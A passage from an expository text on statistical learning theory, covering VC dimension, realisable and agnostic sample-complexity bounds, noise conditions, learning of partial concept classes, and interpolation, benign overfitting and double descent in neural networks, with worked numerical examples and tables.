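Pr( |R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε for some f in H ) ≤ 4 × (most labellings of 2n inputs) × exp(−nε²/8).

For thresholds and 10,000 examples, this gives a margin of 0.107. That is looser than the 64-bit figure, but it holds when the thresholds are exact real numbers. Later proofs have better constants.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, summarises how fast the number of labellings grows. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

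| Class | VC dimension | A pattern it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Intervals on a line (1 inside, 0 outside) | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Upright rectangles in the plane (1 inside, 0 outside) | 4 | Outermost points 1, a fifth point among them 0 |
| Any class of 2²⁰ functions | At most 20 | Varies |

The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class built from sine waves that has one parameter, the frequency, but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably placed points. Counting the functions in a class can also greatly overstate how flexible it is. For example, a class of a million thresholds has a VC dimension of only 1.

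By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings of n inputs once n exceeds d + 1, where e is about 2.718. For upright rectangles and 100 points, the exact form of the lemma allows at most about 4.1 million of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. The number of labellings grows no faster than a power of n, while the exponential factor in the inequality shrinks much faster, so enough examples make the margin arbitrarily small.

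If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough. For every sample size n, there is a set of 2n inputs on which the class can produce every labelling. The no-free-lunch theorem then applies to those inputs, and the perfect function that the learner fails to find now belongs to the class.

Together these two arguments prove the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. A class is learnable if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, some sample size lets a learner come within ε of the best function in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. For binary labels and 0-1 loss, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. In that case uniform convergence holds and empirical risk minimisation learns the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that some tasks other than binary classification can be learned without uniform convergence.

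The theorem gives no useful bound on the gap when the class's VC dimension is finite but much larger than the sample size. This is usually the case for large neural networks, so other kinds of bound are needed for them.

### When some function in the class is perfect

The margins so far hold however the labels arise, but the labels strongly affect how many examples a learner needs. In the easiest case, called realisable, some function in the class has zero population risk, so a single error is enough to eliminate a candidate.

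Consider a candidate with a true error above 0.01. It gets n examples in a row right with probability below 0.99ⁿ. For 1,686 examples, this is about 4.4 in 100 million. Multiplying by the 2²⁰ functions in the class gives 0.046, so with more than 95% confidence, every function that still fits the whole sample has a true error of at most 0.01. The general formula is

n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

Although there are infinitely many thresholds, learning one takes even fewer examples. We can mark off an interval on each side of the true cut-off, each containing 1% of the probability. If the sample includes a number from each interval, any cut-off that fits the sample must lie in one of them, so its error is at most 0.01. A sample of n examples misses a given interval with probability at most e^(−0.01n), and at least one of the two with probability at most twice that, so 369 examples are enough for 95% confidence.

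### When no function is perfect

Conflicting labels make the Bayes error positive, which rules out the realisable case. Theorists call the general case agnostic because they assume nothing about how the labels arise. In this case, the learned function's error only has to be close to that of the best function in the class.

A single error no longer rules out a function. Suppose the best function has a risk of 0.25 and another has a risk of 0.26. On 1,700 examples they make 425 and 442 errors on average, and each count typically varies by about 18. If the two functions err independently of each other, the worse one makes fewer errors in roughly a quarter of samples. In a class of a million functions, many of the worse ones will, by chance, make fewer errors than their risks predict.

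The standard bound uses the chain of inequalities above, with a margin of ε/2 for every function. It requires

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

For the class of 2²⁰ functions, coming within 0.01 of the best takes about 351,000 examples, over 200 times as many as in the realisable case. The difference grows as ε shrinks, since halving ε doubles the realisable figure and quadruples the agnostic one. The University of British Columbia lecture notes *finite classes* reduce the agnostic figure to about 337,000. Their proof only has to rule out that some function looks much better than it is, or that the best one looks much worse.

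Even when no input has conflicting labels, a class may lack a perfect function because the rule that assigns the labels may lie outside the class. For example, detailed medical scans might settle whether an abnormality is present, even though no function in a simple class can classify them all correctly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies how many examples a learner needs in this situation.

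How the required sample grows depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions disagree. If the diameter is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a line, the sample still grows as 1/ε². This is because fixed labels can be scattered irregularly over so many inputs that a learner hardly ever sees the same one twice and can't tell the labels from random ones.

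For a fixed VC dimension and confidence level, if the diameter is a finite number K, the required sample size grows only as K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a class of two functions that disagree on at most 1,000 inputs, the new bound gives about 28,000 examples at an accuracy of ε = 0.01, compared with 88,000 from the standard formula. At ε = 0.001, the new bound gives 284,000 and the standard formula 8.8 million. With a diameter of a million, the new bound is worse than the standard one at ε = 0.01 but better at ε = 0.001.

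Their learner picks the function with the lowest empirical risk, then overrides it on every input in the sample with the recorded label. The override can only help when labels never conflict, because every recorded label is then correct. If labels do conflict, copying a single recorded label can do harm, as it did earlier for *a*. Memorising can therefore help a learner whose class is too simple, but it is riskier when the labels are noisy.

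### Conditions on the noise

The agnostic bound allows for the worst case, in which an input's labels are split almost evenly. If an input has label 1 with probability 0.51, a learner needs thousands of labelled copies to find out which label is more common, compared with a few dozen if the probability is 0.75. Noise conditions limit how close to even the splits can be.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, concentrate on the simplest condition, now usually called Massart noise. Write η(x) for the probability that input x has label 1. The condition is that, for some number h between 0 and 1,

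|2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every input x.

Setting h = 1 rules out conflicting labels, and h = 0 places no limit on them. In the running example h is 0.5, because *a* has η = 0.75 and the other inputs have η equal to 0 or 1. Massart and Nédélec also assume that the class contains the Bayes classifier, the function that predicts the more common label for each input.

The condition helps because it links a function's excess risk to how often it disagrees with the Bayes classifier. If they disagree on inputs with total probability p, and each wrong choice raises the probability of error by at least h, the function's excess risk is at least hp. For example, switching the prediction on *a* to 0 adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the risk. The difference between the two functions' measured errors depends only on the examples where they disagree, and its standard deviation is at most √(p/n). A function with a small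 excess risk must therefore agree with the Bayes classifier on almost all inputs, which leaves very little noise in the comparison. Chance can then hide an excess risk of up to about 1/(nh), instead of 1/√n.

Yan's lecture notes, *Fast rate under margin condition*, give an explicit version for a finite class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most 4 ln(|H|/δ)/(hn). The table applies this bound to the class of 2²⁰ functions, for an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

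| Conflict in the labels | h | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (realisable argument) | 1 | 1,700 |
| Splits no closer than 75 to 25 | 0.5 | 13,500 |
| Splits no closer than 55 to 45 | 0.1 | 67,000 |
| Splits no closer than 51 to 49 | 0.02 | 337,000 |
| No condition (standard bound) | 0 | 351,000 |

How closely the labels are split on each input can therefore matter more than the total amount of conflict. Massart and Nédélec illustrate this with labels split 75 to 25 on every input, which makes the Bayes error 0.25. An older bound that uses only the Bayes error limits the excess risk to the order of √(0.25 × d/n), where d is the VC dimension. Their bound is d/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor, where h is the difference between the two label probabilities, here 0.5. For d = 20 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound is 0.022 and theirs is 0.004. They also prove that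 no learner can do better than the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(nh), up to a constant.

Real data probably include some inputs whose labels split almost evenly. A weaker condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, permits such inputs as long as they are rare, and *Risk Bounds for Embedded Variable Selection in Classification Trees* (2011) uses it to analyse decision trees. In Yan's notation, the probability of drawing an input with η within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. The excess risk then shrinks as n^(−1/(2−α)). With α = 1/2, halving the excess risk takes about 2.8 times as many examples, compared with twice as many in the realisable case and four times as many in the agnostic case. Empirical risk minimisation achieves this rate without being given α.

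These conditions are often impossible to confirm from a sample. Estimating how evenly an input's labels are split takes several labels for that input, and most datasets have only one per input. The assumption that the class contains the Bayes classifier is just as hard to check. The faster rates explain why learning can go better than the standard bound predicts, but a guarantee for a particular dataset usually has to use the slower rate.

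### The best possible rates

Another way to connect the two cases is to use the risk of the best function in the class, usually written τ. The realisable case has τ = 0. For any learner, there are a class of VC dimension d and a distribution for which, with probability at least δ, the population risk is at least

τ + c × ( √(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n ),

where c is a fixed constant. When τ is large the square root dominates, and when τ is close to zero the last term does. To come within ε of the best function, a learner therefore needs a sample that grows roughly as τ/ε² + 1/ε. Conflicting labels enter through τ, which can never be lower than the Bayes error.

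For decades, nobody knew whether a learner could match this limit. In the realisable case, empirical risk minimisation misses it by a logarithmic factor, which *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) describes as unavoidable for that method. Hanneke found the first optimal realisable learner in 2016, and simpler ones followed. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved that a learner can match the limit by splitting the sample into three equal parts, fitting a function perfectly to each, and taking a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the functions are wrong, and functions fitted to separate samples seldom err on the same inputs.

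In the agnostic case, empirical risk minimisation matches the limit when τ is large, and it was long considered optimal for that reason. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) showed that it is not optimal when τ is small. The excess risk of empirical risk minimisation, or of any other learner that must return a function from the class, can then be too high by a factor of √ln(1/τ). For τ = 0.01 the factor is about 2.1, so such a learner can need about 4.6 times as many examples to reach the same excess risk as an optimal one.

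They then built a learner that avoids the factor by combining several functions. It looks for two nearly optimal functions that disagree fairly often. Suppose both have a risk of 0.10 and they disagree on 4% of examples. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those, so both are wrong on 8% of examples. On the 96% where they agree, their error rate is 0.08/0.96, or about 0.083, so the remaining problem is slightly easier. The learner repeats this on the examples where the pair agrees, and trains a separate function for the rare inputs on which some pair disagrees. If it can't find such a pair, all the good candidates are nearly alike, and ordinary empirical risk minimisation already works well.

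The error bound for Hanneke and colleagues' method has extra logarithmic factors when τ is very small. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) removes them with a computationally efficient learner, but its bound has a term of up to 2.1τ instead of τ. This is harmless when τ is around d/n, but when τ = 0.10 it allows a risk of up to 0.21 however large the sample is.

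In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (August 2026), Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy closed the remaining gap with a learner that matches the limit, up to a constant, for every value of τ. Three months later, Zou proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* that the general agnostic sample size, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², is also enough for classes of partial functions.

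These results settle how the required sample size grows, but they don't help decide how many examples to collect. The constant in the abstract of Mathiasen and colleagues is 700 million. For a VC dimension of 20 and τ = 0.10, their bound needs more than 10²² examples to guarantee an excess risk below 0.01, whereas the simple argument for 2²⁰ functions needs 351,000. Their learner also relies on a graph with a vertex for each of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n inputs, which is too large to build for a realistic sample.

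### What such a bound covers

All of these guarantees concern average loss on new examples from the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose a learner uses 10,000 examples to pick a function from the class of 2²⁰ functions, and the function's error on those examples is 0.05. With 95% confidence, its true error is at most 0.08. The bound covers unseen inputs only as part of the average, so a group of patients who make up 1% of the population could receive a wrong prediction every time without violating it.

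The average error on unseen inputs can also be much higher than the overall error. If the sample coverage is 0.95, the function could be wrong on every unseen input and still have a true error below 0.08.

After 369 examples without conflicting labels, a fitted threshold almost certainly errs on no more than 1% of new cases. Any errors fall between the largest number labelled 0 and the smallest number labelled 1 in the sample. The bound gives no assurance about a reading in that interval, where the sample contains no examples.

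## Learning functions that are defined on only part of the domain

A fitted threshold outputs a label even in the interval between the 0s and the 1s in its sample. The sample may have missed inputs that occur there, or no such inputs may exist. In the running example, predicting 1 on the unseen input e doubles the population risk. If e never occurred and had no correct label, the prediction on e would not affect the risk. The same eight examples could come from either case.

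The bounds so far assume that the target has a label for every input and that only the sample is incomplete. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) covers targets that are undefined on part of the domain. One of its examples is deciding whether a photograph of an animal shows a cat. Most arrangements of pixels are not photographs of anything, so the question has no answer for them.

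### Functions with the values 0, 1 and undefined

A partial concept is a function that gives each input the value 0, 1 or ⋆, where ⋆ means "undefined". A partial concept class is a set of partial concepts, and an ordinary hypothesis class is the special case in which ⋆ never appears. The labels in the data are always 0 or 1. When labels do not conflict, Alon and colleagues assume that, for every sample, some function in the class is defined on all the inputs and agrees with all the labels.

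The error rate is still the probability that a prediction differs from the label, so an undefined prediction always counts as an error and a learner gains nothing by abstaining. The learner may output anything where the target is undefined, because no data fall there. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) describes the undefined value ⋆ as meaning that both answers are acceptable. A program that predicts someone's political views, for example, could give either answer on issues where the person has no firm opinion.

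The VC dimension keeps its usual definition, so only patterns of 0s and 1s count towards it and patterns that contain ⋆ don't.

### Classification with a margin

A linear classifier separates the two labels with a flat boundary, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The VC dimension of these classifiers grows with the number of features, so the standard bounds require more examples for each added feature. But inputs with different labels are often well separated. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius R and none lies within a distance γ of the boundary, where γ is called the margin. A partial concept can express this assumption by being undefined outside the ball and within γ of the boundary.

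The VC dimension of the resulting class is on the order of R²/γ², however many features there are. It can be this large because, for example, with R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the class can label 100 points in every possible way if each point is one unit from the centre along its own perpendicular axis. For any labelling, there is a direction with coordinate +0.1 on the axis of each point labelled 1 and −0.1 on the axis of each point labelled 0. The boundary through the centre at right angles to this direction separates the labels, with every point exactly 0.1 away. The upper limit comes from the perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958 that adjusts a linear rule after each mistake and makes at most on the order of R²/γ² mistakes on data with this margin.

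With a million features, the VC dimension is therefore on the order of 100 with the margin and about a million without it. The perceptron outputs ordinary linear classifiers, so a bound based on the VC dimension of its possible outputs would use the larger figure.

The user doesn't have to know the margin in advance. Alon and colleagues list classes with different radii and margins, allow the i-th class a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)), and choose the class with the best bound on the data. These probabilities add up to δ, so the guarantee holds whichever class they choose. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) has since proved the first asymptotically tight bound for such classifiers.

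### The same condition for learnability

Alon and colleagues proved that a partial concept class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, with or without conflicting labels. The classical theorem gives the same condition for ordinary classes, and the optimal sample sizes also grow in the same way. According to Zou, the optimal number of examples without conflicting labels is on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε for both kinds of class. When labels may conflict (the agnostic case), Zou's bound removes an extra factor of up to log²(d/ε) from the 2021 bound. *Learning Partial Concept Classes and Universal Rates Under Massart Noise* derives optimal bounds for labels that conflict but are never too evenly split.

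However, the learners that achieve these sample sizes are quite different, because empirical risk minimisation can fail even on a partial class with VC dimension zero.

### Why a perfect fit is not enough

Consider the class of all functions on a domain of 1,000 inputs that are 0 on exactly 500 of them and undefined on the rest. No function in the class ever outputs 1, so its VC dimension is 0. Learning is trivial because always answering 0 is correct wherever the target is defined, even though the constant function 0 is not in the class.

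A learner restricted to the class must output a function that is undefined on 500 inputs, so it has to guess where the target is defined. Suppose the target is a random member of the class and the sample consists of 200 draws from the 500 inputs where it is defined, all equally likely. The sample contains about 165 different inputs on average, which leaves 335 unseen. The learner can output 0 on the 165 seen inputs, for an empirical risk of zero, but must then choose 335 of the other 835 inputs on which to define its function. By chance, about 335 × 335/835 = 134 of these are inputs where the target is defined. The learned function is then undefined on 201 of the 500 inputs that can occur, so its population risk is about 0.40.

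Reducing that risk to 0.01 takes about 2,300 draws, and the number grows in proportion to the domain's size. Alon and colleagues also give a version with infinitely many inputs, for which no sample size is enough.

Uniform convergence fails here because the VC dimension counts only patterns of 0s and 1s, while the errors depend on where each function is defined. On any 500 of the inputs, the class can produce every pattern of 0s and ⋆s, so some functions will make no errors on the sample but be undefined on many new inputs. If the sets on which the functions are defined also have a finite VC dimension, uniform convergence holds and minimising empirical risk works.

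On its own, this example shows little more than the effect of counting undefined predictions as errors. Replacing every ⋆ with 0 turns every function in the class into the constant function 0, and empirical risk minimisation over that one function succeeds.

### Classes that no learnable class extends

An obvious remedy is to extend every partial function to a total function, one defined on the whole domain, and to learn from the resulting class. This works well for some problems. One example is the class of all partial functions on the numbers from 0 to 1 in which every input labelled 0 is at least 0.1 away from every input labelled 1. Its VC dimension is 11, because at most 11 numbers in that range can all be at least 0.1 apart. If the range is divided into 11 equal cells, each cell is narrower than 0.1, so no function in the class has both labels in one cell. Each partial function therefore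 extends to a total function that gives every cell a single label, and the class of these total functions also has VC dimension 11.

Some partial classes have finite VC dimension but cannot be extended to a class of total functions with finite VC dimension. Alon and colleagues proved this by constructing an example with VC dimension 1.

The construction uses graphs, which consist of points and edges that join some pairs of points. It divides the edges of a graph into n blocks, so that each edge is in exactly one block. Each block must have a left group and a right group of points, and contain an edge from every point on the left to every point on the right. The blocks become the inputs and the points become partial functions. A point's function is 0 on a block if the point is in the left group, 1 if it is in the right group, and undefined if the point is not in the block. For a triangle with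 corners A, B and C, two blocks are enough.

| Point | Block 1 (A on the left, B and C on the right) | Block 2 (B on the left, C on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ⋆ |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The VC dimension of such a class is at most 1. To produce all four patterns on two blocks, the class would need one point with 0 on both and another with 1 on both. The edge between them would then be in both blocks, which the division rules out.

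If an edge joins two points, their functions have different labels on the block containing that edge, so any total extensions of them also differ. Using each point's total function as its colour therefore gives adjacent points different colours. Later work disproved a conjecture by Alon, Saks and Seymour that n + 1 colours are always enough, by finding graphs for which the number of colours needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. By Sauer's lemma, a total class of VC dimension d has at most roughly n^d functions on n inputs. The VC dimension of the extensions must therefore grow without limit as n increases, and a class that combines the constructions for every n has no extension of finite VC dimension.

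It follows that no total class makes every empirical risk minimiser succeed. To prove this, Alon and colleagues add the constant function 0 to the partial class, which leaves its VC dimension at 1. Some total classes cannot fit every sample that the partial class fits. A learner restricted to such a total class always makes errors when the data come only from the inputs of a sample that the class cannot fit.

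Any total class that extends the partial class has infinite VC dimension, so it can produce every pattern of labels on some set of 100,000 inputs. Suppose that these inputs are equally likely and all have label 0, and that a sample of 1,000 is drawn from them. One empirical risk minimiser outputs 0 on the inputs in the sample and 1 on the rest, so its empirical risk is zero and its population risk is at least 0.99.

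That minimiser is contrived, and another one that outputs 0 whenever it can would do perfectly on the same data. The theorem shows only that no choice of class guarantees success for every learner that fits the sample with functions from that class. A particular learner may still succeed because of how it chooses among the perfect fits.

The theorem also requires an infinite domain. For the 40 yes-or-no features used earlier, a construction by Alon and colleagues extends any partial class of VC dimension 1 to fewer than 2^1,500 total functions. It goes through the inputs in a fixed order and predicts each label with a kind of majority vote, which makes at most 40 mistakes on any function in the class. The positions of the mistakes determine the extension, so there are no more extensions than ways to choose up to 40 positions.

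By the earlier formula for finite classes, about 104,000 examples are then enough for any empirical risk minimiser over the extension to reach an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. This sample size grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Minimising empirical risk can therefore work on a finite domain, though building this extension for a trillion inputs would be impractical.

### A learner that consults the whole sample

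To prove that finite VC dimension is enough, Alon and colleagues adapt the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. This learner does not choose a function from the class. For each new input, it takes the following steps:

1. List every labelling of the sample inputs and the new input together that some function in the class produces without undefined values.
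2. Draw an edge between any two labellings that differ on exactly one input.
3. Give each edge a direction, using a rule that ignores which of the inputs is new.
4. Keep the labellings that agree with the sample's labels. If only one remains, predict its label for the new input. If two remain, an edge joins them, and the learner predicts the label at the end to which the edge points.

For example, suppose the class consists of thresholds, and blood pressures of 110, 120, 130 and 150 have true labels 0, 0, 0 and 1. Thresholds can produce the labellings 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111, which form a chain. Let every edge point towards the labelling with more 1s. The table treats each reading in turn as the new one and the other three as the sample.

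| New reading | True label | Labellings that fit the other three | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 0001 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0001 | 0 |
| 130 | 0 | 0001, 0011 | 1 (wrong) |
| 150 | 1 | 0000, 0001 | 1 |

In this example, the learner errs on one reading in four. In general, for a class of VC dimension d, we can always direct the edges so that at most d point away from each labelling. The learner errs only if the edge for the new input points away from the true labelling, so at most d of the n + 1 inputs would cause an error as the new input. Independent draws are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

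Undefined values cause no difficulty, because the graph contains only labellings in which every value is defined. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the graph has a single labelling, all 0s, so the learner always predicts 0.

This bound applies to the error averaged over samples. To reach a stated confidence, Alon and colleagues train the learner on several separate batches and keep the function with the fewest errors on further examples. For a VC dimension of 100, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this takes six batches of 40,000 examples each and about 17,500 more to compare the functions.

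In another version, a majority vote of several predictors fits the whole sample. The vote is therefore an empirical risk minimiser over the class of all total functions, but its guarantee comes from how it labels unseen inputs, because minimising empirical risk over that class guarantees nothing by itself. If labels conflict, Alon and colleagues find the largest part of the sample that the class can fit and apply the vote to that part.

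The method needs the training sample at prediction time, and the graph may be enormous. A short summary can't always replace the sample. For an ordinary class of finite VC dimension, a bounded number of examples and extra bits is enough to reconstruct all the labels in a sample of any size. For the partial class built from graphs, the amount of information needed grows almost as fast as the logarithm of the sample size. *Multiclass Learnability Does Not Imply Sample Compression* (2023) uses a hard-to-compress partial class of this kind to show that some learnable problems with many labels have no short summaries.

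### Many labels, online learning and yes-or-no access to the class

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi, 2022) extends the theory to any fixed number of labels, for data without conflicts. It replaces the VC dimension with the Natarajan dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that can each be assigned two different labels so that, for every way of choosing one of the two at each input, some function in the class outputs the chosen labels. A partial class is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite, and again some learnable classes have no learnable extension.

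In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The learner aims to keep its mistakes within a fixed limit, however long the sequence. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force. Alon and colleagues showed that a partial class is learnable online exactly when this dimension is finite, just as for classes of total functions.

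Online learnability is a stronger requirement than ordinary learnability, so it remained possible that every online learnable class had a learnable extension. Cheung and colleagues found one that does not. A learner can make at most two mistakes on their class, yet every extension of it to total functions has infinite VC dimension. Their lower bound on the VC dimension grows very slowly with the size of the domain. For n inputs it is proportional to log log n, so squaring the number of inputs adds only a constant.

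*Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2024) addressed the size of the one-inclusion graph. Its learner can access the class only by submitting a labelled dataset to a weak consistency oracle, a subroutine that reports whether some function in the class fits the whole dataset. To direct an edge, the learner takes random walks from both ends, changing labels as it goes, and uses the oracle to check when a walk leaves the graph. It then points the edge away from the end whose walks tend to leave sooner. This gives predictions somewhat better than chance, which a standard technique called boosting combines into accurate ones.

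The number of oracle calls grows only polynomially, but the number of examples grows as d³ rather than d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a VC dimension of 100, that is a factor of 10,000. This was still the first oracle-efficient method for partial classes. When labels conflict, the oracle must instead return the lowest empirical risk in the class, but need not return the function that attains it.

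Theorists also use partial classes to prove results on other problems. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses them to study how fast the error falls as the sample grows under a fixed distribution. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) uses them in a proof about uniform convergence, a property that partial classes can lack.

### The suggested link to neural networks

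Alon and colleagues study partial classes partly because of modern neural networks, which have huge numbers of parameters and often predict well after fitting every training label. Bounds based on a limited hypothesis class don't explain this, and with partial classes, learning provably succeeds without such a class. But Alon and colleagues prove no results about networks.

*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) supports part of the idea. It analyses linear classifiers and two-layer networks on particular data distributions, and finds cases where solutions with nearly the largest possible margin generalise although uniform-convergence bounds guarantee nothing. In some of these cases, other solutions whose margin is a constant fraction of the largest fail to generalise. Certain bounds based on the margin are therefore uninformative even for the best solution.

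These results show that a network can generalise without uniform convergence, but they don't show that partial concept classes are the explanation. Showing this would require evidence that real data, such as photographs, satisfy an assumption that a partial class of small VC dimension can express, and that training finds functions suited to it. The 2021 theory assumes such a class, and the margin results concern specially constructed distributions.

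## Models that can fit every label

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every label exactly. Large neural networks can often do this and still predict well on new inputs. Bounds based on the size of the hypothesis class cannot explain why they predict well.

### Random labels

To find out how much a network can memorise, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with random ones (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). They then trained several networks of the time on the altered data, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives their results, in percent, without regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated functions). All four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly.

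| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With ten classes, guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%. Training took only slightly longer on random labels than on true ones. The networks could also fit pictures made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached a training accuracy of 95.20% on random labels.

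A bound based only on the hypothesis class and the sample size must hold for every distribution, including one with random labels. The small Inception network had a gap of about 0.90 on random labels, so a valid bound of this kind must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 0.14. Counting only the functions that training can reach doesn't help, because training reached functions that fit the random labels.

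Two other standard measures fail for similar reasons. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best function in a class can match random labels on the sample, and for these networks it is near its maximum. Uniform stability measures the most that replacing one training example can change the loss. It does not depend on how the labels arise, so it is the same for true labels and random ones.

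Regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise either. Random cropping and weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation can help but is not necessary for generalisation.

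### Repeats and near-duplicates

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with d features each. Their CIFAR-10 pictures had 2,352 features each, so about 102,000 weights would be enough to fit any labels on all 50,000 pictures. Every network in the table has more than ten times that many weights.

The construction uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, chosen so that different inputs get different numbers. The network's output is a line that bends just before each of these numbers. Working from left to right, one can choose the slope after each bend so that the line passes through the next label. Each of the n bends has a position and a change of slope, which accounts for the other 2n weights.

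The theorem requires the inputs to be different. In the running example, the input a has the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, so a network of any size has an empirical risk of at least 0.125. But two photographs that differ in one pixel are different inputs, and a network can give them different labels. If the construction places them 0.001 apart, the line between them needs a slope of 1,000. A new photograph that falls between the two could receive either label. Shrinking or rounding the photographs might make the two identical, and a perfect fit would no longer be possible.

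### How much harm fitted noise does

When labels are noisy, an empirical risk of zero always underestimates the population risk, which cannot be lower than the Bayes error. The gap of an interpolating function is therefore at least the Bayes error, however large the sample, so no bound on the gap can shrink to zero. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) concludes that bounds on the gap are vacuous here. That seems too strong, since a bound of 0.12 would be very useful if the Bayes error were 0.10.

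Fitting noisy labels can raise the error rate on new inputs, as happens with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input. Suppose a clean boundary separates the two labels, random errors then flip 10% of them, and no input occurs twice. In a large sample, the closest training input is almost always on the same side of the boundary as the new one. The rule errs when exactly one of the two has a flipped label, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The best possible error rate is 0.10, and collecting more data does not remove the difference. A majority vote of the three nearest neighbours, which does not fit every training label, has an error rate of about 0.122.

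*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies interpolating methods by the error rate they approach as the sample grows. Overfitting is benign if that rate is the best possible, here 0.10, catastrophic if it is no better than random guessing, here 0.50, and tempered if it is in between, as with the nearest-neighbour rule.

Benign overfitting can occur in linear regression, where the function is a weighted sum of features. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit every label. Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the set with the smallest sum of squared weights if all the weights start at zero. Suppose 1,000 examples have one useful feature with a variance of 1 and a million irrelevant features with a variance of 0.00001 each. The labels depend on the useful feature plus random noise.

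Each example's irrelevant features form a pattern that barely overlaps with any other example's. The weights on them can therefore absorb the noise in each training label with little effect on new predictions. The absorbed noise increases the expected squared error by only about 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, of the noise variance. The weight on the useful feature is slightly too small, because the irrelevant features also absorb part of the signal. It shrinks by a factor of about

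1,000 / (1,000 + 10) = 0.99,

where 10 is the total variance of the irrelevant features.

The irrelevant variation must be both small in total and spread over far more directions than there are examples. If each irrelevant feature had a variance of 0.01, their total variance would be 10,000 and the useful weight would shrink to about 9% of its proper size. With only 2,000 irrelevant features, the absorbed noise would add about as much error as the noise itself. Bartlett and co-authors, whose 2020 paper popularised the term "benign overfitting", proved precise conditions of this kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote a later description of the fitted function as "simple-plus-spiky", with a smooth part that predicts and spikes that fit the noise.

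The results for networks are less favourable. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* reports tempered overfitting in experiments with deep networks of the kind used in practice. Harel and colleagues proved that overfitting is tempered for the smallest network with binary weights that fits a noisy sample. The categories describe what happens as the sample size goes to infinity, so experiments with finite samples can only suggest which one applies.

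### Double descent

The number of features can affect the error in an unexpected way. Suppose 1,000 examples have labels that are pure noise, unrelated to any of their M features, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The best prediction is always the average label. If the noise has mean zero, the least-squares fit adds an expected squared error, in multiples of the noise variance, of

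M / (999 − M) for M below 999, and 1,000 / (M − 1,001) for M above 1,001.

With more features than examples, this assumes the fit with the smallest weights.

| Features | Added error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

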